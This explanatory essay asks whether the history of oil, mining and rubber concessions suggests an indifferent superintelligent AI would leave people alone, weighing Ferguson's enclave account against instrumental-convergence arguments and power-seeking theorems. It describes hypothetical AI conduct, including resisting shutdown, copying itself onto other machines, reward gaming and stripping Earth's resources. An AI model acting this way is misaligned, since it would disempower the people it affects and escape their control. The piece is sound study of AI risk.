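# Does the history of resource concessions suggest that an AI would take resources and leave people alone?

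## What is a resource concession, and what is the claim about AI?

A resource concession is a right that a government or ruler grants a company to extract or grow something in a defined area for a defined time. Oil fields, copper mines and rubber plantations have all operated under concessions. The host state is the government whose territory contains the concession, and the home state is the government of the country where the company is based. The main difference between a concession and a colony is that a concession, on paper, gives the company a right to the resource but no authority over the people who live near it.

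Companies have sometimes crossed that line. But many of them took great wealth from a small part of a country while most of its people went on living where they had before, and people worried about artificial intelligence might hope for a similar outcome. Suppose a very powerful AI wanted Earth's resources and its goals gave no weight, for or against, to what happens to people (an indifferent AI, for short). It might act as an oil company does in a poor country, fencing off what it wants and ignoring everyone else. The question is whether the history of concessions supports that hope, or whether such an AI would use the land, energy and matter that people need to live.

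### Enclaves and the land between them

In *Seeing Like an Oil Company* (2005), the anthropologist James Ferguson describes how extraction can bypass most people. He was responding to James Scott, a scholar of the state, who had suggested almost in passing that global capitalism makes places uniform, as modernizing governments do by imposing grids and standards on a whole territory. Ferguson found that most recent foreign investment in Africa had gone into minerals, above all oil. The money went to guarded sites, often enclosed by brick and razor wire, which had close ties to head offices abroad and very few to the towns outside. He wrote that capital does not flow from London to Cabinda, an oil province of Angola, but "hops, neatly skipping over most of what lies in between."

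A site of this kind is a resource enclave, a place of extraction with strong links to foreign owners and markets but weak links to the society around it. Ferguson borrows the French colonial distinction between usable and unusable Africa to describe the places that investors skip. Companies and their hired guards police the usable areas. The state withdraws from the rest, and aid organizations run whatever rudimentary services exist there, unless bandits or warlords take control first. So the discovery of oil changed the lives even of people whom the oil companies passed over.

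This kind of extraction hardly needs a working society around it. Ferguson cites a study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which the five African countries that drew the most foreign investment in 1994–96 were all in the riskiest category. When asked about political volatility at an oil producers' meeting in 1998, Dick Cheney, then head of the oil-services company Halliburton, replied that you have to go where the oil is. "I don't think about it very much," he added.

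Some mining has been different. On the Zambian Copperbelt, in the late colonial period and just after independence, copper mining brought company towns for about a hundred thousand workers, with housing, schools, hospitals and even social workers. The mines became part of national life, and the miners' union became too powerful for the government to ignore. Ferguson thinks mining has since moved toward the oil model, as the technology has grown more sophisticated and the sites more isolated. He also calls his account a highly simplified sketch and warns that it cannot replace detailed studies of particular enclaves.

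The goods that Ferguson chose also limit what the account can show. Oil and copper are point resources, found in a few places such as an oil field or a mine, while pasture, wild rubber and sunlight are diffuse resources, spread over wide areas. A company that wants a point resource can skip the territory between sites, but a diffuse resource covers the territory, so a company that wants one can skip little of it. The hopping that Ferguson describes may therefore have more to do with geology than with any tendency of powerful organizations to leave people alone.

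### Who expects an AI to leave people alone

The leave-alone scenario is the prediction that a powerful indifferent AI would take resources without killing or displacing humanity. Several people have defended a similar view, usually by arguing that space has far more resources than Earth.

In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2015) argues that humans and other animals can't live unaided outside the thin shell of oxygen around Earth, but AIs can, so they will colonize space in our place. Since they have the whole universe to expand into, he sees no reason for violence between them and us: they "will leave the Earth, and never look back." He compares this to humans leaving the East African Rift Valley, which he calls a terrible desert now, and asks whether anyone wants to return.

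Tipler's AIs are not quite indifferent, however. He expects them to be "born" with a non-violent scientific attitude, because he thinks that science depends on the free exchange of ideas and that violence is a leftover from tribal life. Much of his optimism therefore depends on the AIs' character rather than on the size of the universe. He also says that they may take planets apart, and he has Mars in mind, but he does not explain why they would leave Earth intact.

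Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for early work on neural networks, relies more on the idea that AIs will have little interest in people. In an interview with BCG, *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most beings are interested mainly in others like themselves, with whom they can compete or collaborate. He expects superintelligent AIs to pay attention to other superintelligent AIs, much as frogs do to other frogs. He notes that people are smarter than ants but do not set out to kill them, and that there are still a great many ants. He also argues that resources are abundant. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports him saying in a speech that most resources lie out in space and not in "our thin film of biosphere", and that less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth. He was still lecturing on the theme in May 2026, and his message, according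 to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026), was that AI need not mean the end of humanity.

Platt, a writer quoted by Elon University, describes something closer to the way a company reasons. Platt expects robots to want energy and raw materials as cheaply and with as little regulation as possible, and so to move some of their operations to the asteroid belt, where no rules on pollution or safety apply. This is roughly offshoring, but Platt's robots still work for people and drop their finished products back to Earth.

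The most developed version is a 2025 post by the pseudonymous writer mkualquiera, *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*. mkualquiera argues that the economies of humans and an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, would drift apart until they barely interacted. The ASI would come to value things that people have no use for, which the post gives deliberately silly names such as "hyperwaffles", and it would move to orbit, the deep ocean or the asteroids. People would go back to farming, crafts and looking after one another, and it might seem to their distant descendants that superintelligence had never happened.

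Readers of the post asked the natural question, which is whether an ASI would not also want ordinary matter and energy. The author answered that both exist in vastly greater quantities off Earth, that Earth makes up only about 0.0003% of the mass-energy of the solar system, and that fighting people over it would be a waste of effort. One reader objected that for anything starting out on Earth, the resources of Earth are the easiest to get. The author thought the difference small, but did name three conditions under which separation would fail:

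- The ASI is short of resources early on, before it has developed alternatives.
- Something it cannot replace exists only where people are.
- Its goals specifically require the things that people value.

The author considers all three unlikely. But an early shortage looks like the starting point rather than an exception, because any ASI that people build will begin on Earth, with roughly human technology and supply chains. The author nearly grants this in another reply, describing separation as a possible end state and the transition to it as "extremely dangerous", with extinction as the worst case. The author concludes there that it would be best not to build ASI at all.

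It is hard to say how many people believe some version of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, called it a common claim among "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. Yudkowsky wrote to refute it and defended the opposing view, the atoms argument, that an indifferent AI would take the matter and energy people depend on because it can use them for other things.

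### The argument from concessions

None of these writers mentions oil companies or plantations. Nobody appears to have argued in print that concessions, in particular, show how an AI would treat people, though a longer search might turn someone up. What follows is a reconstruction of the argument, in the form that seems most favorable to it:

1. Concession companies were far stronger than the people who lived around their sites.
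2. They cared little about those people, one way or the other.
3. They mostly took the resource and left the people in place.
4. A powerful indifferent AI would also be far stronger than the people around it and would also care little about them.
5. So a powerful indifferent AI would mostly take resources and leave people in place.

The argument has some force. If premises 1 to 3 are true, there are many cases in which great strength plus indifference did not end in destruction, so it is wrong to think that it *always* must. The argument also doesn't assume, as Tipler does, that AIs will be well behaved.

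The closest thing to it in print is an economics paper. Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks when an ASI that gives human welfare zero weight would still hold back from taking everything. His precedents are rulers and bandits. In the version of his model that is most relevant here, people can neither punish the ASI nor flee from it, and in each period it chooses between seizing all they have and taxing them. (It could also trade with them, but taxing always pays it better.) Seizing everything brings a large payoff *S* once and a small payoff *s* in every later period, because ruined people produce less. Taxing brings a middling payoff *T* every time. If the ASI values a payoff one period away at a fraction δ of the same payoff today, then taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − δ) and seizing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Multiply both by (1 − δ), rearrange,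 and taxing is at least as good when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left side is the discounted loss of later income, and the right side is the immediate gain from seizure. With invented payoffs of 10 for *S*, 4 for *T* and 1 for *s*, the ASI taxes as long as δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a real ASI to be patient enough to tax, because software with backups has no natural lifespan and nearly all of its existence lies ahead.

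The result holds only if *T* is larger than *s*. Thompson argues that it would be, because an ASI would have better uses for its computing power than producing zinc (his example of a useful good) and so would gain by leaving that work to people. But if the ASI could clear the land, put its own machines there and get more than the tax had brought in, *s* would exceed *T*, and no amount of patience would protect anyone.

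Thompson's mechanism is also nearly the reverse of the one in an oil enclave. His ASI spares people because it wants what they produce, whereas the oil companies Ferguson describes pass people by because they want almost nothing from them. Thompson only briefly considers, at the end, an ASI that needs nothing from people. He says it would have little reason to steal but might still do people great harm as a side effect of its own projects, and that humanity might be able to bribe it to do less harm.

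Other people see the same centuries as a warning about AI. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical parallels for the dangers of superintelligence, includes the Portuguese captains of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, who used better ships and cannon to force much larger states to grant them monopolies and concessions. It also includes the British East India Company, which began as a trading firm and ended up taxing and governing large parts of India. These cases do not refute premise 3, which is only about what companies mostly did, but they suggest that anyone who picks examples by their outcomes can draw either conclusion from colonial history.

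A better way to use the history is to ask why a company held back in a given case, because the analogy holds only if the same cause is present in the new case. If a mining company left a village standing, perhaps the ore lay somewhere else, the villagers grew the miners' food, the host state would have sent troops, or clearing the village would have cost more than the land was worth. The village survives in each case, but these reasons lead to very different predictions about an AI that eats nothing and that no government, company or rival AI can stop. For example, Tipler says people stay away from the Rift Valley because it has become a desert. If he is right, the comparison implies that AIs would stay away from Earth if Earth were a desert to them, but whether it would be is the point in dispute.

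"Left alone" can blur three outcomes: people may be undisturbed, as promised in the separation post; alive but displaced or ruled; or dead. Ferguson reports a case of displacement from Sudan, where paramilitaries drove residents off their land and the oil concessions there were then offered as "uninhabited". Thompson's taxed population is alive but ruled, and he acknowledges that his reasoning also covers an ASI that enslaves people and keeps them healthy because healthy slaves produce more. Counting only survivors would wrongly treat both cases as people being left alone. A farmer driven out by an oil company can at least try to live in the next province, but if an AI took over the whole surface of the Earth, displacement would be nearly the same as death.

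## Why might an AI that does not care about people use what they live on?

Whether an AI would take over the surface of the Earth depends on what it would gain, which is where the atoms argument starts. In its best-known form, from Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), the argument is that an AI need not hate you or love you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. Yudkowsky later restated it in a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted and answered. There the AI is a paperclip maximizer, a stock example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It bears you no ill will, but it could turn your atoms into paperclips, so sparing you would mean giving up those paperclips, which Yudkowsky calls an opportunity cost.

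An opportunity cost is what someone gives up by using a thing one way instead of another. A farmer who leaves a meadow unplowed spends nothing but gives up the wheat it could have grown. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's sentence is about human bodies, which are a small and inconvenient source of carbon and water. The argument is much stronger if it is about farmland, rivers and sunlight, because people would die without those even if an AI left their bodies alone.

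At about the same time, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a more general reason. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that advanced AIs of almost any design would share certain tendencies, or drives, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a robot that only wants to play chess. It will resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. It will also try to break into other machines and copy itself onto them, because more computers would improve its chess. More space, time, matter and usable energy likewise help with almost any goal, and the robot has no reason not to take them unless its goal gives some weight to the people who get hurt. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the name instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals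 have reason to pursue some of the same means.

### Regions, resources and indifference

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the part of these verbal arguments about resources into mathematics, partly to answer people like Tipler who expect AIs to leave humanity alone.

They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, an agent chooses an action in each region from those its resources allow. A resource is anything that makes further actions possible, including technology as well as energy and matter. Actions can consume, return or produce resources. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total score.

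The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score, whether the region is forest, city or bare rock. Such a region can still be useful to the agent, but only for what the agent can take from it and use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions in a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and produces some new ones. Their example is solar panels, which eventually collect more energy than it took to build them.

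Now let *u* be the best score the agent can reach in all the other regions while taking nothing from region *i*. Suppose a cheap lunch in region *i* would supply the resources for a plan that scores *v* in the other regions, and that the lunch does not tie up anything that plan needs. Theorem 2 states that if the agent is indifferent to region *i* and

*v* > *u*,

then every best plan takes resources from region *i*. The proof is short. Region *i* adds the same constant *c* to the total whatever happens there, so a plan that takes from it can score *v* + *c*, and a plan that takes nothing scores at most *u* + *c*.

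Theorem 3 deals with an agent that cares a little. Let Δ be the difference between the scores of the best and the worst state of region *i*, which is the most the agent could lose by ruining it. If

*v* > *u* + Δ,

every best plan still takes resources from the region. A little concern doesn't help if the gain elsewhere is larger than the whole of that concern.

Neither result is deep, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro convincing. The conclusion is only that the agent takes *something* from the region, and a single oil well in a province of farmers would satisfy that. But the proof doesn't depend on how large a region is. If the agent can act on each village or field separately, we can treat each one as its own region and apply the same argument to it. The agent then takes from one field after another until the next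 would use more resources than it yields, or until more resources would no longer improve its results elsewhere.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. Every bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for something used up, like ash. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to end with as many 1s as possible, with the 1s in each region weighted by how much it cares about that region.

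An invented example has two regions of four bits each. People live in the region whose bits are 1111, and the other region's bits are 0000. The agent starts with no energy. It gives each 1 in the other region a weight of 1 and each 1 in people's region a weight of *w*.

If the agent leaves people's region alone, it has to get its energy from the other region. It burns two of the 0s there and uses the two units to flip the remaining two, which gives XX11, or two 1s. If it burns people's region instead, it gets four units and can flip all four 0s in the other region, which gives 1111. An indifferent agent has *w* = 0, so it chooses four 1s over two and burns everything people have.

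With some concern for people, the sum changes as follows:

| Bits burned in people's region | Most 1s possible in the other region | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4*w* + 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3*w* + 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2*w* + 3 |
| 3 | 3 | *w* + 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

Sparing people's region scores higher than burning it when 4*w* + 2 > 4, or *w* > 1/2, so the agent spares the region only if it values each bit there more than half as much as a bit elsewhere. An agent that valued those bits a third as much would score about 3.3 by sparing the region and 4 by burning it, so it would burn it. Burning half the region never scores higher than both sparing it and burning it all, so the agent has no reason to compromise.

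The threshold is one half because each extra 1 in the other region takes two units of outside energy. One unit replaces the energy the agent would have gotten by burning a local bit, and the other flips that bit. The threshold would change with different starting bits. If the other region had started as 1111, the agent would have had nothing to improve there and no reason to burn anything.

An agent may also care about a region and still change it. Suppose people like their region to read 0101, and the agent cares equally about that region and the other one, which still reads 0000. There are now six 0s. The agent's best plan is to burn three of them and flip the other three, so none of the 0s that people wanted survives. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect something similar in the real world, because human preferences are complicated and an AI's preferences would probably not match them. The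 theorems do not prove this additional claim about AIs.

### Why plenty elsewhere does not settle the matter

Tipler and mkualquiera both rely on the fact that space holds far more resources than Earth. In this model, that is not enough to make an AI leave Earth alone. A company with only one drilling rig may well ignore the poorer of two oil fields for years, but an agent that can use the output of each site to equip another can have both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant that computers may be easier to cool in space and that sunlight may be easier to harvest in the asteroid belt, but answer that the AI could do all of this and use Earth as well. It would hold back only if taking Earth too would use up more resources than it yields.

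Over time, an AI could get far more energy from the sunlight that falls on land than from everything living there. Each square meter of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day. The living matter on an average square meter holds on the order of 100 million joules, which is only about ten days of sunlight. People already draw a surplus from the land with much poorer tools than a superintelligence would have. An AI that covered the fields with solar collectors would get nearly all of the available energy without using any of the matter in human bodies.

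An AI might leave Earth alone if people fought back or if its machines could gain more elsewhere. The model accounts for the second possibility, because using a resource counts as a "cheap lunch" only if it doesn't tie up anything that a better plan needs. An AI might therefore ignore Earth for a long time. But the model's agent scores only the final state and loses nothing by being slow, so it has no reason to keep ignoring Earth once the better sites are full. The wealth of resources in space is a reason to think an AI might get to Earth late, but it doesn't show that the AI would never do so.

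Yudkowsky and Soares compare how an indifferent AI might treat people to how people have treated chimpanzees in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although hardly anyone hates them and many people try to protect them. Other people want timber and land, and they could move into the chimpanzees' territory while keeping their own. The comparison is imperfect, since chimpanzees may still exist partly because some people care about them, and an indifferent AI would have no part that cared about people.

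Trade is no better a reason than abundance to expect an AI to leave people's resources alone. Some writers have argued that powerful AIs would cooperate with people because they would gain from it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that their agent would trade, but only while it gained more by trading than by taking. They think it is reasonable to assume that trading gains more as long as the machine is not much more powerful than the whole human race. The same limit applies to Thompson's taxing superintelligence if its own machines could get more out of the land than the tax does.

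### One goal that is never satisfied

Theorem 2 does not apply if the other region is already full of 1s. Likewise, an AI that already had everything it wanted would gain nothing from Earth. Perhaps an AI could be content with the output of one power plant.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that an AI's goals could all be fully satisfied with limited resources. They draw on human desires as an example. Your desire for oxygen has a limit, since you will fight to reach the surface if your diving gear fails, but you don't keep a growing stockpile of oxygen at home. Your desire to make the world better probably has no such limit, and one open-ended desire is enough to give you a use for whatever the others leave over. An AI with many odd goals would therefore run out of uses for resources only if every one of those goals could be satisfied, and the more goals it has, the less likely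 that is.

Even a modest goal can become open-ended. Suppose an AI wants only to paint one car red. It can never be completely certain that the car is red, so it can spend more resources checking. It may also want the car to stay red, in which case it can build defenses around the car, eventually even against aliens who might arrive millions of years from now.

The argument about certainty works for an AI that is strictly indifferent to people, because any gain outweighs a concern of zero. It is much weaker if the AI cares about people even slightly. Going from 99.9999% to 99.99999% certainty is worth less than a millionth of the goal. If the AI valued people's survival at a millionth of the goal, Theorem 3 would no longer imply that it must take anything, and sparing them could be the better plan. So an AI's desire for more resources can be unlimited but very weak, and whether that desire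 is fatal to people depends on whether the AI's concern for them is zero or only small.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI with limited wants would be safe. An AI that would be content with one solar system might want ours. It might see people as a threat, since they could build a rival superintelligence. It would also start on Earth, so the most direct way to get a few solar systems' worth of material might begin with stripping this planet, even if the AI could have reached its goal without doing so. This last reason applies however little the AI wants, provided that it wants more than it can collect without ruining Earth.

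### From useful power to catastrophe

The philosopher David Thorstad has written the most detailed criticism of this line of argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals and denies that disaster follows. He separates three claims that other writers tend to run together:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
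- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Far fewer people would seek control of the whole world than would rob a bank. To predict a catastrophe, one must show that an AI would seek that much control, and he thinks defenders of this claim have given good arguments only for weaker ones.

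People who expect an AI to lack such scruples usually argue that training can reward the wrong thing, or that a goal learned in training can go wrong in new surroundings. Thorstad agrees that both happen. For example, one agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. But he argues that the known cases are far too mild to support that expectation and often involve very simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

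That exchange is evidence that the model understands the objection, but it is weak evidence about what a much more powerful system would do. A system with bad goals could give the same answer, and Thorstad himself notes that such a system would have little reason to reveal its plans.

An earlier paper, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), challenges Benson-Tilsen and Soares directly. Thorstad calls their result for indifferent agents "plausible, but not especially novel", and gives the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He objects to extending the result to AIs in general. Designers choose how much weight an AI gives to the region where people live, and he sees no reason why they wouldn't make it large. They could also cap how much the AI can gain from any goal, make it averse to risk, or give it rules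 that it may not break for any gain. He suspects these writers of imagining a "wise fool", an AI clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand the reasons against doing so.

These are serious objections to the claim that a powerful AI is *likely* to destroy us. But the argument from concessions assumes an indifferent AI, and Thorstad agrees with his opponents about that kind of AI. A defender of the leave-alone scenario can't easily use his reply about the bank either, because Thorstad stays out of the bank out of concern for other people. If AIs would hold back for the same reason, they are not indifferent, and the behavior of indifferent companies is no longer much of a guide to theirs.

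### Power by default

In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues published another theorem, meant to show that most goals favor keeping one's options open, which includes not being switched off. They shuffled which outcomes receive which rewards and counted how many of the resulting goals lead an agent to keep its options open. Thorstad replies by imagining that the single "switched off" state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. The same kind of counting then implies that most agents will go there. If that seems absurd, counting goals is a poor way to predict what a trained AI will do. Turner himself has called a key assumption of the theorem unrealistic, namely that designers who might specify one goal might just as easily specify any shuffled version of it.

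In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the idea. Tarsney treats an agent's goals as drawn at random, with no outcome favored in advance, and measures power by the range of probabilities over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one option offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If the option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Energy and money may come close to doing this, although Tarsney warns that this involves a good deal of idealization.

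Most real choices, however, expand what an agent can do in some ways and limit it in others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to one half, leaving the other three at one sixth each. An agent that is happy with all outcomes but one prefers the first, which makes its success certain instead of five-sixths likely. An agent that wants exactly one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of one half instead of one third. Tarsney proves that no ranking of power can settle every such case without some information about the agent's goals, so knowing that an AI will seek power is often not enough to predict what it will do.

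The prediction improves as the agent gets closer to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other position serves any goal better. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many strong parties, where even the most powerful can't hope for absolute power and seeking it is very risky. Concession companies operated in such a world, but an AI that no government, company or rival AI can stop (an unconstrained AI) would not, so the theory applies better to it than to any company in history.

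Seeking power doesn't have to mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who would all accept anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. But land is harder to share, because the sunlight that falls on a square meter of it can't both grow wheat and power a solar panel.

### Does an AI have to maximize anything?

All of this mathematics assumes an agent that always picks the plan with the highest score, or the highest average score when outcomes are uncertain. Omohundro gives a reason to expect such agents. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive around in circles, wasting fuel. Others can exploit preferences like these, so an AI that can rewrite itself would want to remove them before that happens. According to a standard theorem in economics, an agent with no such weaknesses behaves as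 if it were maximizing something. Tarsney also assumes a maximizing agent but is skeptical of this argument for doing so. He adds that an AI might simply dislike seeking power, in which case we could never be certain that it would seek it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that literal maximizing would take something close to omniscience, and that their model can't be used to predict when a real, limited system would start to behave in this way. They claim only that a powerful system that comes near to maximizing would probably strip the same regions if it could work out how. To avoid the danger, they suggest either not building maximizers or giving the AI the right goals. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that although resources can become useful to a system without any hostility on its part, not every capable AI must therefore seek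 power.

Suppose an AI accepts any plan that is good enough. The proof that it will use people's land then no longer applies, but the AI doesn't gain a motive for restraint. If it is indifferent to people, a plan that ruins their farmland and a plan that spares it can both be good enough, and people's survival gives it no reason to choose the second. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also point out that one good-enough plan might be to build a powerful maximizer to do the work.

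### The same model applied to a company

A concession company is only a rough fit for the agent in this model, because most people in a company care about something besides profit and because no company finds the best possible plan. But if the directors consider only profit and give no weight to the surrounding district, the model predicts that the company will use every piece of land that yields more than it costs to take and work, and will leave the rest.

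The costs include wages and guards, as well as anything the host state, the neighbors or a rival might do in response. Land next to an oil field may have no oil under it. Because that land yields the company nothing, even a small cost is enough to keep the company out, and a farmer may live there undisturbed beside people who don't care about the farm. In the model, this apparent tolerance results only from the land having no value to the company. If the company found oil under the farmhouse, the model predicts that the company would move in as soon as the oil was worth more than the cost of removing the farmer.

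So an indifferent company stops expanding only where expansion is unprofitable. Where the next hectare was worthless or expensive to take, the model predicts premise 3 of the argument from concessions, that companies mostly took the resource and left the people in place. Surviving neighbors are therefore evidence against the atoms argument only if the company stood to gain by removing them and held back anyway.

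## How much land did concessions use, and did they stay small?

Companies often acquired rights over huge areas, sometimes most of a country, and then used a tiny part of them. A concession's footprint is the land the company physically uses or ruins, as distinct from the whole area the contract covers.

### Land on paper and land in use

Harvey Firestone, an American tire manufacturer, wanted a source of rubber outside the British Empire, which controlled much of the world market. In 1926 he found one in Liberia, a small, heavily indebted West African republic. Under the deal described in ProPublica's *A Century of Blood, Sweat and Profits*, he could lease up to a million acres (about 4,050 km²) for 99 years at six cents an acre. According to the history site Liberia Past and Present, that was 4% of the country's territory and nearly 10% of what people then considered its arable land. Firestone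 could select the land himself, paid almost no tax on it, and lent the government $5 million through a subsidiary.

His company seems never to have used most of this allowance. Bridgestone Americas, the present owner, gives the plantation's size as 118,990 acres in *Firestone Natural Rubber* and calls it the largest continuous natural rubber operation in the world. The amended contract listed by OpenLandContracts, a database of land deals, has the same figure for the production area and runs until 2041. This area is about 480 km², or 12% of the original allowance and roughly 0.4% of Liberia. Because rubber trees need good soil, the plantation takes up a larger share of the country's farmland, a little over 1% if the old estimate of arable land is right.

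William Knox D'Arcy, a wealthy London investor, got far more land on paper. In 1901 the Shah of Persia granted him the exclusive right to find, produce and sell oil and natural gas for 60 years. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's Evolving Role* (2001), the concession covered about 1,242,000 km², all of Persia except five northern provinces. Those provinces lay toward Russia, whose government had tried to block the deal.

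For seven years D'Arcy and his backers gained almost nothing from the concession. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, they had abandoned several wells and were about to give up on oil when they struck a large reservoir at Masjed-e Soleyman, in the southwest, in May 1908. A map in Qatar Digital Library's *Persia Anglo Persian Oil Company’s Concession* shows the company's oil field in that region and a pipeline to the refinery at Abadan, near the head of the Persian Gulf. Good figures for how much land the company used in those years are hard to find, but even if the wells, pipeline and refinery took up 500 km², a deliberately high guess, that would be 0.04% of the concession.

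| | Firestone in Liberia | D'Arcy in Persia |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the country | about 111,000 km² | about 1,650,000 km² |
| Area granted | up to 4,050 km² (4%) | about 1,242,000 km² (75%) |
| Area used | about 480 km² today (0.4%) | at most 500 km² in the early years, by a generous guess (0.03%) |

The grants were large because companies wanted a choice of sites and protection from competitors. D'Arcy did not know where the oil was, so he needed the right to look almost anywhere, and he didn't want a rival to drill next to him once he found it. His contract covered three quarters of Persia, but nearly all Persians lived nowhere near an oil well, so the area of the grant overstates his impact on them.

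### All the world's mines

Two famous concessions may not be typical, but satellite images give some idea of how much land extraction takes up worldwide. For *An update on global mining land use* (Maus, Giljum and colleagues, 2022), trained interpreters examined 2019 images of the land within 10 km of 34,820 recorded mining locations. They outlined the pits, waste heaps, ponds and processing plants they could see, including small informal diggings. The outlines enclosed 101,583 km², which is roughly the area of Iceland and about 0.07% of the Earth's approximately 149 million km² of land.

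Other estimates differ mainly because researchers draw the boundaries differently. Maus and colleagues included patches of forest stranded between pits. Another team traced each pit and heap more tightly and got about 66,000 km². *Global surface mining and land reclamation of time series from 1985–2022* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) merged those two maps, cut away edges that had stayed green for two decades, and got 82,552 km². The largest estimate, 145,738 km², comes from *A data-driven approach to mapping global commodity-specific mining land-use* (Maus, 2026), which added volunteers' maps that include many quarries. Mining covers between 0.04% and 0.1% of the Earth's land by these estimates, while farming covers more than a third.

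These maps include state-owned mines and places where people dig for gold by hand, and they leave out plantations and ordinary oil and gas fields, so they do not measure concessions specifically. But they show that extracting point resources takes little land, which fits Ferguson's picture of hopping capital.

Xu and colleagues also found that the land miners newly disturbed each year rose from about 214 km² in the late 1980s to a peak of 1,943 km² in 2015, then fell to 1,373 km² in 2022. Between 2004 and 2024, the tonnage of fuels, ores and other minerals extracted worldwide rose by about 75%. Since 2018, plants have returned to old mine land about as fast as miners have cleared new land, or faster. This doesn't show that the old land has recovered, because satellites can't easily distinguish a restored forest from weeds in an abandoned pit.

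Even concessions that use little land can take land that people need. Miners disturbed 13,600 km² of cropland between 1985 and 2022, about a third of all the land they disturbed and more than any other land type in the study. That is a small share of the world's cropland, but the people who farmed it may not have been able to spare it.

### Why companies stopped where they did

The simplest limit on how much land a concession uses is geology. At Ok Tedi, a gold and copper mine in the mountains of Papua New Guinea, the ore body is on average less than 1 km² in area but about 800 meters deep, so the company mostly has to dig down to get more ore.

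Opening a new site is also expensive. Ok Tedi required an initial investment of $1.4 billion, a record at the time according to Hettler et al. (1997). The mine sends its copper concentrate through a pipeline to a river port, and barges carry it to a ship in the Gulf of Papua. In country like this, every new mine needs its own roads, power and transport, so enlarging an existing pit usually makes more sense than opening several others. Investors can also lose patience, as D'Arcy's backers nearly did.

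Demand also limited how much land companies used. A rubber company earns only what tire makers will pay, and if it produces too much, it drives down the price of its own product. Rubber prices collapsed within a few years of Firestone's deal, which is probably one reason so much of the million acres stayed unplanted.

Finally, companies tend to begin with the best and most accessible land, so each further hectare brings in less. Suppose that the best hectare for a rubber plantation yields 1,000 kg a year, and that the yield falls by 5 kg for every thousand hectares already planted. After *x* thousand hectares, the next one yields

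1,000 − 5*x* kg.

If planting and working a hectare for a year costs as much as 600 kg of rubber sells for, the company stops expanding when 1,000 − 5*x* = 600, at 80,000 hectares. If better machines halve the cost, it expands to 140,000 hectares. If the price of rubber halves instead, the same costs equal the value of 1,200 kg, and the company plants nothing.

These numbers are invented, but they show how easily the limit can move. If costs fall, the company wants the land of the people just beyond the 80,000th hectare, even though nobody's feelings about them have changed. An AI whose costs kept falling would also want more land, even if its attitude toward the people living there stayed the same.

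### Downstream of Ok Tedi

A company can also ruin land it does not want to own. *Mining for the Future* (2002), a case study commissioned by a project of the International Institute for Environment and Development, traces how this happened at Ok Tedi, which is unusually well documented.

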